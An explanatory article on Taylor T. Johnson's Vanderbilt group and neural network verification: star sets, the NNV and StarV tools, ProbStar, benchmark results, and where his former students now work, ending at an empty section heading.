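# Taylor T. Johnson's students and his influence on neural network verification

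## Johnson's group at Vanderbilt and the problem it works on

Taylor T. Johnson is a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee, where he directs the Verification and Validation for Intelligent and Trustworthy Autonomy Laboratory (VeriVITAL). His group works on neural network verification, developing methods and software for proving that neural networks behave safely, especially those that control physical machines such as cars, aircraft and underwater vehicles. Its main software, the Neural Network Verification tool (NNV), describes regions of space using star sets, a method that other tools have also adopted. Johnson also co-founded VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for such tools. His influence on the field is partly that of his students and postdocs, who are first authors of much of the technical work and several of whom are now professors or industry researchers.

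### The verification problem

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard test case in the field. Its logic was originally stored in very large lookup tables, and researchers trained neural networks to replace them. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice (no action needed, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, and strong right turn). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

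If the intruder is straight ahead and closing fast, "no action needed" is bad advice. This situation covers a range of values for each of the five numbers, so it describes a five-dimensional box with far more points than anyone could test. The bad outputs also form a set, which contains every list of scores in which "no action needed" is lowest. Verifying the network means proving that no point in the box leads to a point in the bad set.

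In his workshop slides *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, Johnson (2024) writes this in symbols. Let M be the network, X the set of inputs and S the set of unsafe outputs. The output reachable set M(X) contains every output M(x) for x in X. The network is safe on X exactly when M(X) ∩ S is empty, meaning that no reachable output is unsafe.

Sampling can't establish that. Johnson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. This matters for neural networks because small changes to a network's input can change its output drastically, and much of the field's work is about this weakness. For an image classifier, X is the set of all images that differ from a given picture by at most some small amount ε in each pixel, and the network must give the same answer for all of them. *Neural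 Network Verification for Robustness of Malware Classifiers* (Johnson, 2024) gives a sufficient test: the classifier is robust around that picture if the lowest score the correct class can get anywhere in X is above the highest score any other class can get.

### Sound, complete and "unknown"

A verifier can answer that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. If the property fails, the verifier should supply a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it always reaches a yes or a no given enough time, though that can be longer than anyone is willing to wait.

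The "unknown" answers come mostly from over-approximation. Computing M(X) exactly takes a lot of computation, so many methods compute a simpler set that contains M(X) and perhaps more. If this set doesn't overlap S, neither does M(X), and the proof is valid. An overlap is inconclusive, because it might contain only outputs that the network can't produce.

For example, a toy network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One neuron computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. That sum is the absolute value of x, so it never goes above 1. If an output of 1.5 or more counts as unsafe, the network is safe. But a quick verifier that tracks only each neuron's range finds 0 to 1 for both, and therefore 0 to 2 for the sum. That range includes 1.5, so the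 verifier has to return "unknown", because it doesn't track that the two neurons can't both be positive at once.

NNV offers both options. Its exact method is sound and complete, and it has a family of faster methods that are only sound.

### Why exact answers cost so much

The toy example is easy to fix by splitting it into cases. When x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero and the network outputs x. When x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the network outputs −x. In each case the network is a linear function whose largest value is 1, so the property is proved.

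Exact methods for ReLU networks do this at scale. They start from a polytope, a flat-sided region described by a list of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. Each layer first applies a linear map and adds a constant, which turns the polytope into another polytope. The layer then applies the ReLU to each neuron. If a neuron's value is positive over the whole polytope, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is negative over the whole polytope, the neuron outputs zero. If the value can have either sign, the method has to cut the polytope in two where the value is zero and handle each part separately. Both parts are still polytopes after the ReLU, so the method can continue to the next layer, with more pieces than before.

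Every such neuron can double the number of pieces, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ. Johnson's slides work through a small network with three inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1, two outputs, and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each. Its 49 ReLUs have 2⁴⁹ conceivable patterns of positive and negative neurons, about 563 trillion. Most of these patterns never occur, just as the toy network's neurons are never both positive. The exact output set is a union of 1,250 polytopes, which is still a lot for a network with no practical use.

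Johnson notes that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. One could replace the 1,250 pieces with their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. The hull is simpler, but it also includes the gaps between the pieces, and the unsafe set might lie in one of those gaps.

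The size of the input set matters as well as the size of the network. Johnson's malware slides report a case study by Preston Robinette, a doctoral student in the group, and colleagues, on networks that sort malicious programs into families after turning each program's bytes into the pixels of an image. On the slowest of three networks to verify, NNV certified 88% of 125 samples when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255, at an average of 85 seconds per sample. With three grey levels the share fell to 67% and the average time rose to 710 seconds. (The samples that NNV didn't certify needn't all have counterexamples. Some may just be cases it couldn't settle.)

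Although the problem is NP-complete, Johnson estimates that the largest networks verification tools can handle have grown about tenfold a year since roughly 2017, up to hundreds of millions of neurons. Both can be true because NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a neuron count leaves out how large an input set the tool could handle and how precise the answer was. Johnson lists the volume of the input set as a separate obstacle. He also warns that newcomers who apply the tools blindly to whatever network they have often get nowhere, and he advises designing networks for verification from the start, using mostly ReLUs and few ReLU layers in a row.

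Researchers must also decide what to prove. In the malware study, many of the altered images correspond to no working program, so a proof about them may have little bearing on what an attacker could do. Johnson calls specification, the writing down of the right requirement, the major open challenge in the field, and a faster verifier doesn't help with it.

### Networks inside a control loop

A proof about an ACAS Xu network in isolation shows that the network won't give one kind of bad advice in one kind of situation, but not that the two aircraft will stay apart. That depends on how the aircraft respond to the advice and what the network advises at each later step, from their new positions.

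To cover this, the verifier has to treat the network and the machine as one system, called a neural network control system. The machine, which engineers call the plant, has a state x, such as its position and speed, that changes according to a differential equation x′ = f(x, u). The network takes the state as input and outputs the command u. A verifier such as NNV starts from a set of possible initial states and computes the set of commands the network might issue, then the set of states the plant might reach under those commands by the next control step. It repeats this from those states for a fixed number of steps. If none of the resulting sets of states includes a collision, the system is safe for that long.

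This is harder in several ways. Any over-approximation error at one step becomes part of the input to the next, so the sets can grow until they touch the unsafe region even if the real system never would. The proof covers only the chosen number of steps. It is also a proof about the equation f, so it may not hold for the real aircraft if f models it poorly. The plant may be harder to analyze than the network. When the plant's equations are nonlinear, NNV relies on CORA, a separate tool for computing reachable sets.

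### From hybrid systems to neural networks

Johnson worked on the plant side of this loop well before he worked on neural networks. According to his curriculum vitae, updated in October 2025, he earned a bachelor's degree at Rice University in 2008 and a doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2013, under Sayan Mitra. His dissertation was about networks of hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton combines a finite set of modes with quantities that change continuously within each mode. The usual simple example is a thermostat that switches a heater on and off while the temperature drifts. Passel, a tool from that period, verified that aircraft stay safely separated under certain air traffic control protocols.

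Johnson became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Arlington in September 2013. In the summers of 2014 and 2015 he worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, with Stanley Bak, who remained a frequent co-author. His work in those years included HyST, a program that translates hybrid automaton models between the formats of different verification tools. His group later used it to supply plant models for NNV. He moved to Vanderbilt in August 2016 and became an associate professor in 2021.

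Johnson turned to machine learning in about 2016, according to his slides, and the publication list suggests that the change was fairly small. Weiming Xiang had joined as a postdoc in November 2015 to work on switched systems, which jump between several sets of equations. In October 2017 Xiang, Hoang-Dung Tran and Johnson published a paper on estimating the output reachable set of switched linear systems, and in March 2018 they published one on nearly the same problem for multilayer neural networks. Johnson's slides put Xiang's name beside the polytope method and Tran's beside star sets, which suggests that Xiang did the detailed work on the first and Tran on the second.

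DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded the new direction. Johnson's home page lists him as a co-investigator, under his Vanderbilt colleague Gabor Karsai, on a project in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme from 2018 to 2023. The group worked through that programme with the defence company Northrop Grumman on autonomous underwater vehicles, including networks that detect pipes and obstacles in sonar images.

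### Where the former members went

Johnson's CV lists ten former doctoral students and four former postdocs. Eight of them have done the most to spread the group's verification work. His February 2024 slides list where seven of the eight went after leaving, though some of these entries are now out of date. The slides show the eighth, Diego Manzanas Lopez, as still in the group.

Tran went first to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and has since moved to the University of Florida, according to Florida's *From Rising Stars to AI investigators, meet CISE’s new faculty members* (2025). Xiang is now an associate professor, according to Augusta University's undated staff page, *Weiming Xiang*. Luan Viet Nguyen did his doctorate at Arlington during Johnson's years there. *Welcome to Luan V. Nguyen's Homepage* lists postdoctoral posts at Pennsylvania and Notre Dame before his present job at the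 University of Dayton, and his slide for a National Science Foundation meeting (2024) confirms the Dayton post.

Nathaniel Hamilton's position is less certain. Clouse, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) list his employer as Parallax Advanced Research, in Beavercreek, Ohio, in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy*. The September 2025 agenda for MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *AI for Contested Space Workshop* lists him at the University of Dayton Research Institute, while his undated web page still lists Parallax. The agenda is the latest dated source, but a single line in it is weak evidence that he changed jobs.

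Manzanas Lopez is a "former" member only because he finished his doctorate. He stayed at Vanderbilt and describes himself as a research scientist there, and Johnson's curriculum vitae lists him under postdocs and research scientists. Patrick Musau, who has moved furthest from the subject, writes that he works at Google on the performance and affordability of AI applications. Neelanjana Pal went to MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, the language the group used to write NNV.

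| Person | Role and years in the group | Next post | Latest post found | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang-Dung Tran | Doctoral student, 2015–2020 | Assistant professor, University of Nebraska–Lincoln | Assistant professor, University of Florida | University of Florida, September 2025 |
| Diego Manzanas Lopez | Doctoral student, 2017–2022; then postdoc | Postdoc, Vanderbilt | Research scientist, Vanderbilt | Manzanas Lopez, undated; Johnson, October 2025, for the postdoc |
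| Patrick Musau | Doctoral student, 2017–2022 | Google | Software engineer, Google | Musau, undated |
| Nathaniel Hamilton | Doctoral student, 2017–2022 | Parallax Advanced Research | University of Dayton Research Institute | MIT Lincoln Laboratory, September 2025 |
| Weiming Xiang | Postdoc, 2015–2019 | Assistant professor, Augusta University | Associate professor, Augusta University | Augusta University, undated |
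| Luan Viet Nguyen | Doctoral student (Arlington), 2014–2018 | Postdoc, University of Pennsylvania | Assistant professor, University of Dayton | Nguyen, November 2024 |
| Xiaodong Yang | Doctoral student, 2017–2022 | Research scientist, Visa Research | Visa Research | Johnson, June 2024 |
| Neelanjana Pal | Doctoral student, 2019–2023 | MathWorks | MathWorks | Johnson, June 2024 |

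## Star sets and their adoption by other tools

In the polytope method that Xiang, Tran and Johnson worked on in 2017, cutting a piece is easy because it only adds an inequality to the piece's list. Applying a layer's linear map to a piece is much harder. Unless the map is invertible, a program may have to find all the piece's corners, map each one and work out new inequalities that fit the result, and even a plain box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. Both operations take little computation with star sets, which Johnson's group didn't invent but applied to neural networks in 2019.

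### Where star sets come from

Star sets began as a way to predict which states a physical system can reach. Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, studied systems whose state follows a linear differential equation. Such a system with n dimensions needs only n + 1 simulations, one from a central starting state and one from each of n neighbouring states. Combining the differences between these simulations gives the result for every other starting state.

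Their example is a car with a constant acceleration of 2, starting at velocity 3 and position 3. After 2 units of time, it has velocity 7 and position 13. Starting one unit faster leaves it one unit faster and two units farther along, while starting one unit farther along leaves it one unit farther along. These three runs are enough to calculate where the car can end up from any set of starting states around the centre, square or disc, because the shape only limits how much of each difference to add.

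Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, adapted the idea to systems with outside disturbances that can change at every time step. They allowed only linear constraints on the weights so that they could look for unsafe states with linear programming, for which good solvers have existed for decades. They also dropped the rule that a star can't have more basis vectors than dimensions, because each new disturbance needs its own basis vectors. Their largest test system had 10,914 dimensions, about a hundred times as many as other tools could handle.

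Johnson isn't an author of either paper, but he took his doctorate at the University of Illinois, where Viswanathan was, and had worked with Bak at the Air Force Research Laboratory.

### How a star set works

In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, took over the 2017 definition and applied it to ReLU networks. Johnson is the last author. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the weights α₁ to αₘ. It contains every point

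x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d.

Any bounded polytope can be written in this form, with the centre at the origin, the coordinate axes as basis vectors, and its original inequalities as constraints on the weights.

A layer's linear map y = Wx + b turns the centre into Wc + b and each basis vector vᵢ into Wvᵢ. The constraints don't change, so there is no need to find corners. Cutting the star keeps only the points where Hx ≤ g. Substituting the formula for x gives (HV)α ≤ g − Hc, where V is the matrix with the basis vectors as its columns. The cut adds this constraint on the weights α and leaves the centre and basis unchanged. One linear program then determines whether any points remain.

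A zonotope has the same form, except that its only constraints keep each weight between −1 and 1. It can't include the extra constraint that a cut adds, so cutting a zonotope usually produces a set that isn't a zonotope. But a program can find the range of a neuron's values in a zonotope just by adding up some absolute values. With a star, finding the exact range requires solving linear programs for every neuron, which can take up most of the running time in a large network.

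### A worked example

For example, a layer might take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The property to prove is that the two outputs always sum to less than 2.5.

The input star has its centre at (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and weights α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1, so the weights equal the inputs. The linear map changes the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which produces a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Each neuron's value can be positive or negative, so the exact method cuts the diamond twice and gets four stars.

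| Sign of x₁ + x₂ | Sign of x₁ − x₂ | Constraints added | Outputs after the ReLUs | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂) | 2 |
| Positive or zero | Negative or zero | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (α₁ + α₂, 0) | 2 |
| Negative or zero | Positive or zero | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | (0, α₁ − α₂) | 2 |
| Negative or zero | Negative or zero | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

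The sum never goes above 2, which proves the property.

The faster method keeps a single star. It treats each ReLU output as a new variable y and confines it to a triangle. If the value z going into the ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the three sides of the triangle are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here both neurons range from −2 to 2, so the third side is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper limits gives (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2, which is x₁ + 2. That can be as large as 3, so the method returns "unknown". One of the points it can't rule out comes from the input (1, 0), where the triangles allow both outputs to be 1.5, although both are actually 1.

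Still, 3 is better than the 4 that a verifier would get by tracking only each neuron's range, because the single star records that both outputs depend on the same x₁ and x₂. Each new variable also adds a basis vector, so this two-dimensional star has four, which the 2016 definition wouldn't have allowed.

Other methods use looser shapes. The zonotope method, DeepZ, replaces the triangle with a parallelogram, which in this example allows sums as low as −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. DeepPoly, another fast method, keeps the top side of the triangle but only one of the two lower sides. If it keeps y ≥ 0, it allows the first output to be anything from 0 to 2 at the input (1, 1), while the star's triangle allows only the correct value, 2.

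In the worst case, the exact method still produces as many stars as the polytope method produces polytopes. The relaxation always produces one star, with at most N extra variables and 3N extra constraints for a network with N neurons.

When a property is false, the exact method can also find every input that breaks it, while most verifiers stop at one. Suppose the sum had to stay below 1.5. In the first row of the table the sum is 2α₁, so the unsafe part of that star is where α₁ is at least 0.75. Because the weights are still the original inputs, every input with x₁ ≥ 0.75 and x₂ between −x₁ and x₁ breaks the property. Doing the same for the other rows gives the complete set of counterexamples.

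### The 2019 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested both methods on the ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. They reported results for 17 pairs of a network and a safety property. The property holds in every pair, so a perfect verifier would prove all 17. The main competing exact method was Reluplex, a solver that uses logical search to work through the ReLU cases.

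| Method | Kind | Properties proved, of 17 | Average speed compared with Reluplex | Cores used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | Exact | 17 | 19 times faster | 90 |
| One-star relaxation | Over-approximation | 14 | 118 times faster | 1 |
| DeepPoly | Over-approximation | 6 | 150 times faster | 1 |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | Over-approximation | 5 | 12,734 times faster | 1 |

The exact star method's 19-fold speed-up over Reluplex comes mostly from hardware. The star method ran on 90 cores, and Reluplex didn't use parallel computing. In the one test reported on a single core, stars took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. With ten cores, the star time fell to 80 seconds. Stars have an advantage in parallel computing because separate stars can go to separate cores with little coordination, but the speed-up doesn't show that they need less computation than Reluplex.

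The comparison with the group's earlier polytope method is fairer, since both methods ran on 90 cores. The polytope method hit the one-hour limit on 7 of the 17 properties, and the star method was on average more than 70 times faster.

The relaxation looks like the more useful result. It proved more than twice as many properties as DeepPoly in about the same time, usually around six seconds. Zonotopes took about a tenth of a second or less, but a fast answer is of little use when it is "unknown". However, the researchers rewrote DeepZ and DeepPoly inside NNV, so the times may not match those of the original software. The ACAS Xu networks are also small, with 300 hidden neurons each.

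A second experiment used five networks that recognize handwritten digits. For one image of a "1", the researchers looked for the largest change to every pixel that each method could prove harmless. On a network with five hidden layers and 250 neurons, the star relaxation reached 0.0101 on the normalized pixel scale, against 0.0095 for DeepPoly and 0.0087 for zonotopes. On the two networks with a single hidden layer, all three reached the same value, which suggests that the tighter triangles help mainly as errors build up across layers. The exact method hit its one-hour limit on four of the five networks. On the smallest, it reached at least 0.0058 before memory ran out, compared with 0.0048 for the relaxation.

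Stars gave tighter answers than zonotopes but were slower, so in 2021 the group combined them by using a zonotope as a pre-filter. The zonotope gives a rough range for each neuron, and the tool solves linear programs only where that range leaves the neuron's sign uncertain. NNV still uses this method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that NNV's entry first searches for a counterexample by simulation. If it finds none, it tries a loose star relaxation, then a tighter one with the zonotope pre-filter, and then exact analysis where possible.

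### ImageStar

Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Flattening the picture into a long vector and writing each filter as an enormous matrix would waste a lot of memory. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* by leaving the pictures unflattened. An ImageStar has a centre image and basis images in place of vectors, with the same linear constraints on the weights of the basis images.

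Convolution is linear, so the method can run each image through the layer with ordinary convolution code. It applies the filter and its added constant to the centre image, and the filter alone to each basis image. Average pooling, which replaces each small block of pixels with its mean, works much the same way.

Max pooling keeps the largest pixel in each block, and which pixel is largest may depend on the weights. In one of the paper's examples, a block contains a pixel with value 4 + α, where α is between −2 and 2, and another with value 3. The first is larger when α is above −1, so the exact method splits the set at −1. The relaxation instead adds a variable that must be at least 4 + α, at least 3, and at most 6. Solving linear programs to find the range of every pixel in a large image could take about ten hours for a single layer, so the method first estimates the ranges quickly and solves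 linear programs only for the pixels still in doubt.

Tran and colleagues trained three digit classifiers and tested their robustness on 100 correctly classified images. An attacker could darken the brightest pixels to any value in a small range near black. Zonotopes couldn't prove any network robust. In the hardest setting, with about 25 pixels under attack, ImageStar proved 71 cases on the small network and DeepPoly proved 65. On the medium network, ImageStar proved 88 and DeepPoly 38. On the large one, ImageStar proved 99 and DeepPoly ran out of memory. DeepPoly was faster on the small network and slower on the other two, though the group was again using its own version of DeepPoly.

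The most notable result is for VGG16 and VGG19, two well-known image classifiers. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. But each input set was tiny, a very short line segment in a space with about 150,000 dimensions. To build these sets, the researchers took 20 pictures of bell peppers and used an existing attack to find a change to each picture that fools the network. They applied 96% to 98% of that change, then allowed at most another one or two ten-millionths of it.

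On these segments, ImageStar and DeepPoly each proved 85% of the VGG16 cases and between 95% and 100% of the VGG19 cases. In a separate test on one picture of a pepper, the exact method found a point at 98% of the attack where VGG19 classified the image as a strawberry, while the relaxation returned "unknown". Tran and colleagues argue that every method, including theirs, can handle large networks only when the input set is small, and the VGG19 results are likewise limited to small input sets.

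### Who uses star sets now

Johnson's own group is still the heaviest user of star sets. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds versions of them for uncertain network weights, video and graphs. The group has also written n2v, a free Python successor to NNV. It works with the machine-learning library PyTorch and doesn't need a MATLAB licence.

Stanley Bak, now at Stony Brook University, has the next closest ties to Johnson's group. He helped develop star sets before the group used them, and he co-wrote the ImageStar paper. The VNN-COMP website lists him and Johnson as the general chairs for 2026. His tool nnenum is hard to count as independent adoption because it grew partly out of a 2020 paper on ReLU networks that he wrote with Tran, Kerianne Hobbs and Johnson.

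Bak's team used the star-set method for ReLUs and the ImageStar method for convolutions in its tool, nnenum. The main change was to use several levels of over-approximation, from coarse to fine. nnenum can still fall back on exact analysis, so it remains complete for ReLU networks. According to the team's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, nnenum is written in Python, and the 2026 version uses less memory for convolutions and handles some networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers.

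Bak and Doug Wehbe also built Vibecheck, a newer verifier, over two months in 2026. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI system write the code. They used Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding".

Vibecheck uses star sets and five other techniques: bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming (linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers), tuning the slopes of the ReLU bounds, and a fast search on graphics processors that splits hard cases into smaller ones. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, far ahead of nnenum. Its graphics-processor search and slope tuning are a more likely explanation for the gap than star sets, which both tools use.

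AI-written code also raises the worry that a verification tool's proofs could be wrong. The organizers marked none of Vibecheck's answers wrong, which is encouraging but doesn't show that all its proofs are correct. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a claim that a property holds, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

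There is little sign in the competition that teams outside this circle have adopted star sets. Among the teams behind the 13 tools entered in 2026, only those of NNV, n2v, nnenum and Vibecheck mention them. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, also compute reachable sets, but with zonotopes. SuperSimple, from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, uses bound propagation.

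A different team at Aachen did take up star sets. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, László Antal, Hana Masara and Erika Ábrahám (2023) extended the exact and relaxed star algorithms from ReLU to other piecewise linear activation functions. They also removed the requirement that the input set be bounded.

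## The later work of Tran, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and Hamilton

Of the group's former members, Hoang-Dung Tran has taken star sets furthest. At Nebraska–Lincoln he at first kept building on NNV, and with his student Mykhailo Ivashchenko and others he extended star sets to binary neural networks, which run on very small devices because their neurons output only −1 or 1. *Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability* (Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that splits stars in two, as the exact ReLU method does, but fixes the neuron's output at −1 in one part and 1 in the other. On a network with 220 neurons, the method was up to 3,600 times faster than Marabou, Reluplex's successor. EEVBNN, a tool that considers only a finite grid of inputs, did better than star sets on the same tests. The team added the method to NNV, and NNV's web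 page, *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification*, lists the paper.

In 2025 Tran's group, by then in Florida, presented a separate tool in *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues. The tool rewrites NNV's main star-set methods in Python and adds two new kinds of star set. Their co-authors work at Toyota and don't include Johnson. The National Science Foundation has paid for much of this work. It gave Tran $529,041 for his verification tool in 2023, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tran's verification tool to make autonomous vehicles safer and smarter* (2023). The University of Florida's *Dung Tran* page lists a further grant for StarV that runs until September 2027.

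### Sparse star sets

The first new kind saves memory. An ImageStar needs a basis image for every pixel that an attacker can change, and each basis image is as large as the whole picture. VGG16's first layer enlarges each one by turning it into 64 filtered copies with 3.2 million numbers in all. With 3,000 changed pixels, the basis images would hold about 9.6 billion numbers, or 38 gigabytes. Nearly all of these numbers are zero, because the first layer's filters are three pixels square and one changed pixel affects at most 576 of the 3.2 million numbers.

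StarV's SparseImageStar stores only nonzero values and their positions. To do this, it flattens each image into a column, which discards the information about which pixels were neighbours. Convolution depends on that information, so StarV computes the new positions by shifting the stored ones, without rebuilding the full image. In a test with 20 changed pixels, the sparse sets needed at most 38.91 megabytes, while NNV needed up to 0.59 gigabytes, about 15 times as much.

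StarV is also up to 8.45 times faster than NNV. The largest gain was on a medium-sized digit classifier, where NNV took 5.4 seconds per image and StarV took 0.64. Sparse storage explains little of the gain, because StarV's ordinary ImageStar, which stores all the zeros, was up to 6.94 times faster than NNV and beat the sparse version in every test on the large classifier. In the easiest test on that classifier, the sparse version took 0.53 seconds and NNV took 0.55. Tran and colleagues attribute the speedup to their way of computing convolutions, which both StarV versions share. StarV and NNV proved almost the same share of images robust.

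The sparse sets matter more on VGG16, where memory runs out. The team let between 200 and 3,000 pixels change in one picture of corn. The table shows how long each tool took to prove that the classification stays the same. β-CROWN is a bound-propagation tool.

| Pixels changed | StarV, sparse | nnenum | β-CROWN | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 643 s | 744 s | 26,782 s | Out of memory |
| 400 | 1,089 s | 1,355 s | Over 12 hours | Out of memory |
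| 1,000 | 2,512 s | Over 12 hours | Over 12 hours | Out of memory |
| 3,000 | 7,709 s | Out of memory | Over 12 hours | Out of memory |

Each pixel could change by only 0.001/255, a thousandth of one grey level. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so the proofs don't cover any attack made by editing the file. The team also ran the rival tools itself, and gave nnenum and β-CROWN a version of the network with ReLUs in place of some other layers. The tools' developers might have got better times. An independent comparison would help, but StarV isn't among the tools that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition.

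### ProbStar

An ordinary verifier gives the same result whether a property fails on one input in a billion or on half of them. Tran and his co-authors introduced ProbStar in 2023 to distinguish these cases. A ProbStar is a star set whose weights α follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), truncated at the edges of the input range. Its probability is the chance that randomly drawn weights satisfy its constraints Cα ≤ d.

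StarV runs the exact star method, intersects every output star with the unsafe region, and adds up the probabilities of the parts that remain. The parts don't overlap, so the sum is the probability of a violation.

In the earlier two-input example, the outputs must sum to less than 1.5, and inputs covering 14% of the input square break this rule. Suppose each input follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of a third, which puts the edges of the square three standard deviations out. The probability of a violation is then only about 1.1%, because most of the bad inputs are near the edge.

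StarV also has a faster mode that limits the number of stars by dropping any whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. It reports a lower bound, which leaves out the dropped stars, and an upper bound, which counts them as unsafe. The method requires piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU and, for control loops, a plant with linear equations.

### A result that doesn't add up

For ACAS Xu network 1-6 and property 2, StarV's published violation probability does not match the sampling estimate in the same table. The network violates this property whenever "no action needed" gets the highest of the five scores. StarV's exact method produced 376,352 output stars, of which 80,621 contained unsafe outputs, and gave a violation probability of about 9.07 in a million. At that rate, ten million random samples should contain about 91 violations, but the sampling estimate is 0.4 in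 a million, which corresponds to four.

A count that averages 91 usually varies by about ten either way, so a count of four would practically never happen by chance. The fast mode's lower bound of 3.9 in a million also conflicts with the sampling, since it implies at least 39 violations.

A difference in definitions explains almost none of the gap. StarV gives the input range a probability of 0.9866, the chance that five independent Gaussian inputs all lie within three standard deviations of their means. Its violation probabilities are therefore fractions of the whole distribution, including the part outside the range. The sampling seems to draw only from inside the range, because on another network, where every input violates the property, it gives a probability of 1 and StarV gives 0.9866. Correcting for this difference raises the expected count from 91 to 92.

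According to Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, the 2023 version of the method gave yet another answer for the same network and property, an exact result of 18.7 in a million, about twice the 2025 figure. Goubault and Putot describe the same input distribution, with each standard deviation a third of the distance from the centre of the range to its edge.

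The StarV paper doesn't explain the gap. One possible cause is approximation error in the last step of the calculation. The star method can find the unsafe regions exactly, but the Gaussian probability of a region with many slanted sides has no simple formula, so a program has to approximate it numerically. Here the average unsafe star has a probability of about one in ten billion, and small errors could add up over 80,621 of them. The sampling code could also be at fault. Goubault and Putot's own method can't show which figure is right, because its guaranteed range for this case, from 0 to 2%, includes all three. Rerunning the sampling would be an easy first check, since it took under four minutes.

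NNV, Marabou and nnenum each find that the network violates the property, so only the frequency of violations is in doubt. Until someone finds the cause, StarV's very small probabilities are best treated as rough, even where the tool reports them as exact.

Other groups use ProbStar as a point of comparison. Goubault and Putot compare their bounds with it, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most notable recent method. Neither team builds on star sets. Li and colleagues divide the input space into boxes and use bound propagation to decide which boxes are safe. They criticize ProbStar for handling only ReLU networks, although StarV had by then added a few similar functions.

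### Rules about time

Safety requirements often involve time. For example, a car may be allowed to get too close to the one ahead briefly but not to stay there. Tran's group therefore built ProbStar Temporal Logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually" over a fixed number of steps. The language is part of a joint project with Augusta University, where Johnson's former postdoc Weiming Xiang works. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes it as one of the project's aims.

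To check a formula, StarV computes the reachable set at each step. It then turns the formula into a list of alternative ways to satisfy it, each of which is a ProbStar. These can overlap, so StarV adds their probabilities and corrects for double counting. On an adaptive cruise control system, StarV took 1.8 to 29 seconds, depending on the number of steps, while an earlier method took 13 to 357 seconds. The earlier method returns a score for how firmly the system satisfies the formula, not a probability, so the two results can only be loosely compared.

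Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, gives an example for the same kind of system, with a formula describing a car that gets too close at some point within T steps and stays too close for the next five. The reported probability is about 1.9% for T = 20 but 1.2% for T = 30. A longer window gives the event more chances to happen, so its probability can't fall. Either the formula on the slide isn't quite the one the tool checked, or one of the numbers is wrong.

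### NNV 2.0, NNV3 and n2v

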